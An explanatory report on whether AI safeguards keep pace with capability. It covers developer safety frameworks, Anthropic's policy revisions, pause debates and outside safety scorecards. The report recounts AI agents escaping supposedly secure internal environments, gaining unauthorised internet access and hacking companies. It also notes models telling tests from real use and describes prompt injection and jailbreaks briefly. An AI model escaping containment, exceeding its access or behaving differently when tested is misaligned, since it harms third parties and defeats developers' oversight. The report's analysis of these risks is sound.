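# Whether AI safety measures keep pace with capability across developers and countries, and how readiness can be assessed

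## What does it mean for safety measures to keep pace with capability?

AI safety measures, or safeguards, are what companies and governments use to try to prevent or limit harm from AI models. They range from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to securing the computers that store it. Many plans for advanced AI assume that every company and country building these models will have good enough safeguards by the time the models are dangerous enough to need them. People discuss this assumption by asking whether safeguards "keep pace" with capability, but they use the phrase for several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

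### Frontier models and the harm they could do

The models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning that a single model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of the day, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. As models improve, one that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary, but it still has any dangerous capabilities it had then.

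The same skill is often both useful and dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) gave the example of coding in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The ability to write good code also helps attackers break into computers, but developers cannot simply remove it because customers pay for it.

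Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with a model, for example by using it to carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that they cannot stop or correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, warned of both in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports his statement that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

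The two call for different protections. A filter that blocks requests for bomb recipes doesn't stop an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) from breaking into a system nobody wanted it to touch. In summer 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss far more severe loss-of-control scenarios, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities for that.

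### What the main safeguards do

Developers build some safeguards into the model during training. They can filter the training data, for instance by leaving out virology papers so that the model learns less about how to make a pathogen. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb instructions.

Other safety measures are applied around the finished model. A filter is a separate program that checks what users type and what the model answers, and it might catch a recipe for a nerve agent before the user sees it. Monitoring looks for patterns in use, and a developer may close the account of someone who splits a request for help with a cyberattack into a dozen harmless-looking pieces. Access limits restrict who can use the model. OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities,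 according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026). Sandboxing confines an agent, for example by cutting off its internet access.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers. Protecting them from theft, such as by encrypting the files, matters because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests.

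Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers combine them, a strategy called defence-in-depth. If refusal training and a filter each miss one harmful request in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred gets past both. But some failures are shared. For example, a request written in a cipher that neither can handle gets past both.

### Promised, in place, working

A company that says it has dealt with the risk of biological misuse may mean that it has promised protections, that it has put them in place, or that they stop people who try to get around them. Anyone can read a promise, but to learn whether the protections are running, someone has to look inside the company or take its word. Finding out whether they work requires attacking them or studying real users' attempts to get around them.

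At the end of 2025, there was more evidence that companies had made safety commitments than that they had kept them. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, their policies for handling severe risks, more than double the number a year earlier. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that no standardised external audits exist. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring to new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

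It is harder to say whether protections work, and the available figures are not reassuring. One well-studied attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, to make it misbehave. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues compiled figures that developers had reported for their own models. Success rates had been falling, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. If every try had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%, so a developer could truthfully say that its model resists 93 attacks in 100. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their tries are not independent. These figures cover only one kind of attack and do not show how well the new biological safeguards work.

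### The timing condition

A safeguard must be working before the capability that needs it is available. If a developer needs nine months to build and test a safeguard but foresees the dangerous capability only six months ahead, the capability will be available for three months without the safeguard, even if work starts on the day of the forecast. In general, if work starts that day, the period of exposure is the time needed to build and test the safeguard minus the warning time, or zero if the warning time is longer.

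Safeguards can therefore improve every year, however quickly, and still arrive three months late each time. Foresight also matters as much as engineering, because an extra month of warning reduces the delay as much as cutting a month from the building time.

Without a forecast, the developer discovers the capability when it tests the finished model. The warning time is zero and the exposure is the full nine months, unless the developer holds the model back. Many safety frameworks rely on holding models back through if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Such a commitment replaces the nine months of exposure with a nine-month delay, during which the developer may lose customers to one that does not wait. The commitment fails if the tests miss the capability, and Bengio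 and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

The date when a model counts as "available" also depends on the danger, so a safeguard that is ready on release day can be on time for one danger and late for another. For misuse by the public, the relevant date is the day of release. For theft, it is the day the weights exist. For loss of control, it is the day the model first runs with enough freedom to do damage, which may be months before any customer sees it, as the escapes from internal environments showed. The British government's AI Security Institute made the same point about the whole field in October 2026, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

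Models also keep changing while developers build safeguards for them. According to the 2026 report, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a team that spends nine months building a safeguard for today's agents will deploy it against agents that can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

### One developer and ten

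One developer may meet the timing condition while others miss it. One company's protections do little to prevent misuse if another company offers the same capability without them, because people with bad intentions can choose which model to use.

Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of having adequate safeguards when they need them, and these chances are independent, so a failure at one developer gives no information about the rest. The 95% is an illustration, not an estimate of how developers are doing. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and with twenty developers it falls to about 36%. For ten developers to have a 95% chance as a group, each would need about 99.5%. Adding developers raises the risk of a successful attack because one developer with inadequate safeguards is enough to let it happen. Adding layers of safeguards within one system has the opposite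 effect, since any good layer can stop an attack.

The ten developers' chances of success are probably not independent. Developers use many of the same training methods and read the same research, so a safeguard that works at one is more likely to work at another. Bengio and colleagues also point out that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and so may share vulnerabilities. If success at one developer makes success at the others more likely, and each still has a 95% chance, then the chance that all ten succeed is higher than 60%. It rises to 95% if they all succeed or fail together. The lowest it can be is 50%, if no two developers ever fail at the same time and their ten 5% risks add up. So 60% is a fairly pessimistic estimate if each developer really has a 95% chance.

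This is less reassuring than it sounds, because linkage doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is 0.5 (ten developers times 5%). It only makes failures more likely to happen together. The chance that all ten developers fail at once, leaving no well-protected model anywhere, is 5% if they are fully linked and about one in ten trillion if they are independent.

A bigger weakness is that the example gives every developer the same odds. If one of the ten had a 50% chance instead, the group's chance would fall from 60% to about 32%, still assuming independence. Even if the developers' outcomes were correlated, the group's chance could not exceed 50%, because it can't be higher than that of its weakest member. Competition may also push every developer's odds below 95%, whether or not their outcomes are independent. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing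 risk may lose ground to faster rivals, and that countries face a similar choice if they believe others are not taking comparable measures.

### The judgement of the International AI Safety Report 2026

More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues conclude that capabilities "are improving faster than many experts anticipated", while current techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient". They say it is "unclear" whether today's safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, and the contributors disagree about this.

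Press coverage was blunter than the report. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology site heise, said that existing safety practices "cannot keep up". That claim is about how fast safeguards are improving, while the report's conclusion is about how good they are now. Safeguards that are improving but insufficient might be catching up or falling behind. Finding out which would require measuring how fast both safeguards and models improve, and the report describes the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited. It even says that general-purpose systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure.

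The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and official bodies have since used stronger words. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first findings on a web page, which warned that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The matching heading in the full text, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026), says instead that capabilities are advancing faster than "the ability to measure or govern them". The AI Security Institute wrote in October that progress had outpaced "several practices" for managing risk, so other practices may have kept up. Together, these statements make it hard to maintain that safeguards are comfortably ahead, but they do not establish how far behind safeguards are, or at which developers.

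AI models change quickly, while evidence about their risks and how to reduce them comes in slowly, so governments have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Waiting for more certainty may leave society unprotected because, under the timing condition, the delay uses up the notice developers have to prepare. If the developer with six months' notice spends four of them confirming that the danger is real, its exposure grows from three months to seven.

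A government that acts early risks locking in the wrong measure. Under some rules, for example, whether a model needs extra care depends on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

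## What have developers promised to do as their models grow more capable?

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers tie safeguards to what a model can do, rather than to a date or the computing power used to train it, to try to avoid acting too early or too late. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

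Under a typical framework, the developer names a risk, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model would make that risk serious. The developer then tests new models against the threshold and applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches it, or holds the model back if those safeguards aren't ready. Holding a model back is the most burdensome step for the developer, and Anthropic no longer promises to do it.

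### One threshold, from risk to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets a threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It gives no figure for how much help is significant.

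Testing was harder than Anthropic expected. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model that passes a knowledge test can't necessarily guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory. Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote the policy in February that the results were still ambiguous, and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

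In May 2025 Anthropic activated a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) as a precaution, without proof that its models had crossed the capability threshold. The package includes filters, with exemptions available to trusted users such as vetted researchers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the protections, and has tightened security around the model's weights. It says that the policy led it to develop better filters and that the whole package came at a reasonable cost.

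A higher threshold covers new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who can now design such a weapon. For such models, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to resist even well-staffed attackers. This would probably require security close to SL4, a standard from the think tank RAND that is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's own promise falls short of what it says safety requires. It commits only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threat.

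Developers can also change a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached this higher level if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model has had to be able to replace a scarce specialist, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But the damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to act sooner or later than before.

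### How the promise to pause disappeared

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards. However, it could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version of the commitment, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. Williams and Freund report that this version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

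Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. The October 2024 version allowed six months between rounds of full testing instead of three. Anthropic admitted in its change log that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, but it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they need not stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access.

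Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed language describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It also stopped specifying safeguards for more distant levels of capability and moved SL4 security from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that the new version did not lower any safeguard already in place.

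Four smaller revisions followed. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Anthropic has made some promises that don't depend on what other companies do. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical misuse. It will let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. It will also publish two new kinds of document, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

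Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe its models' dangerous abilities and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover some models used only within the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks its argument about loss of control into separate claims, such as the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This makes it easier for critics to say which claim they think is wrong.

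Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most of them less certain than commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027 and finished in October 2026. Anthropic may change its goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it is failing to meet them.

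Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether work goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models are dangerous anyway.

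### When Anthropic would still have to wait

The current policy still contains two promises to delay, both dependent on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those past a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second promise, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

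These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would not be far enough ahead for the first to apply and the careless competitor would rule out the second. Competition also puts the most pressure on safety in this situation. A further clause requires Anthropic to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

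The clauses may soon matter because Anthropic said, in a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build. Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

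Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports, but it does not require a pause. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to unpublished data, was already conducting one such review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

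### The other frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Meta and xAI followed. All four issued new versions in 2025. These differ most in what happens when a model reaches a threshold and in how much weight each company gives to competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, so safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI promised to halt work until it had decided what those safeguards should be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another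 developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly announce the change to its requirements, and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), which a corporate governance body must approve before general release. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

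Meta's framework of February 2025 based its commitments on harmful outcomes rather than on model capabilities. Meta promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and to stop developing one that "uniquely" enabled such an outcome if it couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the second promise implicitly depend on competitors, because a model no longer uniquely enables an outcome once a rival's model enables it too.

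xAI took a different approach in August 2025 and set limits on how its models behave. It aimed for them to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, including those about biological weapons. This is easier to check than a phrase such as "significantly help". But it measures the safeguard rather than the danger, and one answer in 20 may be enough for a persistent user.

### The case for and against stopping alone

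Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment by arguing that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one careful company paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the commitment in anticipation of the problem.

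It also gave other reasons. RAND considers its highest security standard, SL5, currently impossible to meet, and says that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might force it to stop.

One objection to safety promises that lapse under competition is that they fail when they matter most, which is when competitors are moving fast. A company that stops development also removes the risk from its own models, whatever its competitors do. This matters especially for loss of control, because a company that doesn't build a model avoids the risk of that model escaping.

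Whether a lone pause reduces risk depends on how competitors react. In the earlier example, ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of failing to have adequate safeguards, so the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, that falls to about 37%. But if stopping hands the lead to a more reckless developer, the benefit disappears once that developer's own chance of failure rises from 5% to about 10%. If it rises further, the pause does harm, which is the outcome Anthropic expects. The calculation leaves out any wider effect of a pause, such as persuading a government to act.

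Williams and Freund think this wider effect is real. A company that stopped would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, which might prompt others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment anyway would not get the same reaction. They conclude that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

Even so, their overall view of the new policy improved as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exceptions meant that the commitment was never unconditional. They prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't follow, and they value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the old promise was binding, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without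 the added openness. They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

Others were much harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the Center cited the dropped pause commitments in its announcement. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026),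 in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the organisers counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges about future safeguards. Calling the change quiet is hard to defend, since the company published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect. Whether the change makes the company unsafe depends on what it does without those pledges.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he did not reply point by point. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because job candidates and customers reward those practices. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could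 build AI safely, but he sets no threshold for stopping.

### Pausing together

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reported that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January to work on safety and security. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay.

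Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure safety measures "keep up with the pace of development". The pause was voluntary and came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which counts against the view that it would never accept the drawbacks of pausing. But the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, and it could have decided not to wait.

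Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This gives a sense of how long one company thinks it can wait alone. The leading developers want others to join them in any longer delay.

In 2026, the leaders of three developers gave conditional support to joint limits on AI development, but their positions differed. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said at Davos in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and companies to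 control the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Those limits would change over time.

It is unclear what participants in a pause would have to stop doing. A pause could apply to training, public release or internal use. Anthropic, for example, has delayed training one model and paused general release of others, and it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. If a company stopped releasing models to the public but still used them internally to build better ones, much of the risk of losing control would remain.

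The companies also haven't agreed what would trigger a pause, who would check that everyone had stopped, or what would allow work to resume. The condition that everyone must join is also hard to meet, because a single refusal releases all the others. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited AI that improves AI for the recent leap in its Gemini models. The next day, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on such self-improvement.

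## How do developers compare when outsiders grade them?

Developers' published safety frameworks total more than 100 pages, and few people will read and compare them all. Some outside groups therefore score the developers. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, grades only what companies promise in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader criteria, including test results, past incidents and how companies treat whistleblowers. Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second on both scorecards, though their marks are low.

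### Marking the written promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies for SaferAI on the frameworks they had published, as they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides how much risk to accept, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions.

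Developers get a mark on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than vague wording such as "we may consider". On outside audits, for instance, the Emirati company G42 got 90% because it promised yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic got 75% because its roughly yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. Google DeepMind got 10% because it mentioned outside expertise without committing to an audit.

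Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 followed with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, and xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA each scored 16%. Magic, Naver and Cohere had the lowest scores, at 11%, 10% and 8%. The median was 18%. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI had helped it write its framework, as the researchers disclosed.

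The gaps between companies on one scorecard mean more than the percentages themselves, which depend on the standard used. Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it is a third of the way to being safe, because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. An easier standard produces much higher numbers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, scored companies on 42 practices from a list of emerging safety processes. It found that no company met more than 82% of them, and it meant this as a criticism.

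### What a company could reach by copying its rivals

Low marks might only show that the standard is unrealistic. To test this, Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest mark that any of the 12 companies earned on each criterion and combining those marks using the usual weights. For example, if one company scored 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 90%, each would average 50%. The peer ceiling would be 90%, which is what a company would score if it copied the better half of each framework.

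On the real criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. To reach it, a company would need to adopt G42's risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group, Anthropic's dedicated officer, NVIDIA's safety drills and many other provisions. At least one company has already put each of these in writing, so the others can't easily argue that such promises are premature. The ceiling only combines texts, however, so it doesn't show whether one company could carry out all the commitments at once. Even 54% is a low score, because the other 46 points are for commitments that no company has made in full.

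The room for improvement varies a lot between the four areas.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet. If so, a company could fix much of its governance by choosing to, but would need new research to analyse its risks well.

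Almost all the frameworks share three weaknesses. Companies look for dangers they have already listed, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and none scored above 10% for a process to find new kinds. This matters for the timing problem because a company has no warning of a danger it isn't looking for. Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. Companies use words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. For loss of control, most companies describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will have.

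The companies also scored poorly on oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference. Scores were much higher on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten companies scoring at least 50%.

These scores are for the 2025 frameworks. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and part of its score for leadership came from the pledge on dangerous models that Anthropic has since removed. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. SaferAI has since updated the ratings on its website, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

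### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's fourth index, from July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, press reports, published test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades for the domains they knew about. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

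| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | no framework |
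| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | no framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | no framework |

The institute told reviewers what each letter grade should mean. In the current harms domain, a C means occasional moderate failures, with serious harms "mostly controlled", and an F means widespread failures and minimal or ineffective safeguards. Anthropic got a B-. xAI got an F, partly because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

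Companies received their worst grades in existential safety, which covers how well they have prepared for future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Of the six domains, it is the most relevant to whether safeguards will be ready in time. The reviewers considered each company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The institute wrote in its summary that no company exceeded a C-, but the highest grade in its results table is a D+.

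Even that D+ may overstate readiness. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the others only because of their research and their support for outsiders. A company can publish a lot of good research without having a plan that would work. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A company might see that a model is planning something harmful but be unable to stop it.

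In risk assessment, the same three companies tied with a C+. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The institute also found almost no independent review of the companies' own safety tests. Some outside testers receive money from the developers whose models they test.

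### Flat grades while models improve

Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* hardly changed in a year, going from 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition to 2.67 that December and 2.66 in July 2026. Across the same three editions, OpenAI went from 2.10 to 2.31 to 2.28, and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.08 to 2.01. Models improved a great deal over that year.

Whether a flat score means that safety fell behind depends on how the reviewers marked. If they applied the same standard each time, safety practices stayed about as good while the dangers grew. If they expected more from companies with more capable models, practices may have kept pace. The institute asks for absolute standards, which favours the first reading, but some of those standards concern whether serious harms are under control, and those get harder to meet as models become more capable. The reviewers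 themselves concluded that companies had not kept pace, pointing in particular to the weakening of earlier promises to pause.

The scores of lower-ranked developers fluctuate. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. Some of this may reflect real changes at the company, but the institute also changed its panel and added two indicators for the latest edition, on military use and the handling of major incidents.

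### American, Chinese and European companies

The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Its grades support the claim that no region is free of the problem, but not that all regions do equally well, because the four highest scores all went to American-owned companies.

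The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. But scores within the American group run from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread almost twice the gap between the averages. Two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than xAI. A company's home country therefore helps predict its grade, but a buyer or regulator who relied on that alone would make serious mistakes.

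Mistral came last despite the European Union's lead in regulating AI. It was the only European company in the index, so its result doesn't represent the rest of Europe, and laws may take time to change what companies do. Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so.

Chinese and American companies are especially difficult to compare because American companies publish voluntary policies, while Chinese companies tend to follow government rules and standards. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to the Chinese system to make the comparison fairer. In December 2025 it found that Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. Its 2026 index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to this regulatory environment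 rather than to their own initiative.

People who want to misuse AI can choose which model they use, so failing grades would be most alarming at the companies with the most capable models. But DeepSeek, for example, had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the index in April 2026. The institute kept it in the index because it continued to invest in advanced research.

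### Companies that disclose more score higher

The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. The four that didn't answer (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places.

Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also helps a company's grade directly, because the survey gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack and because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered in earlier years but not in 2026, when its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including large gaps in its risk assessments, and the published grades don't show how much each reason counted.

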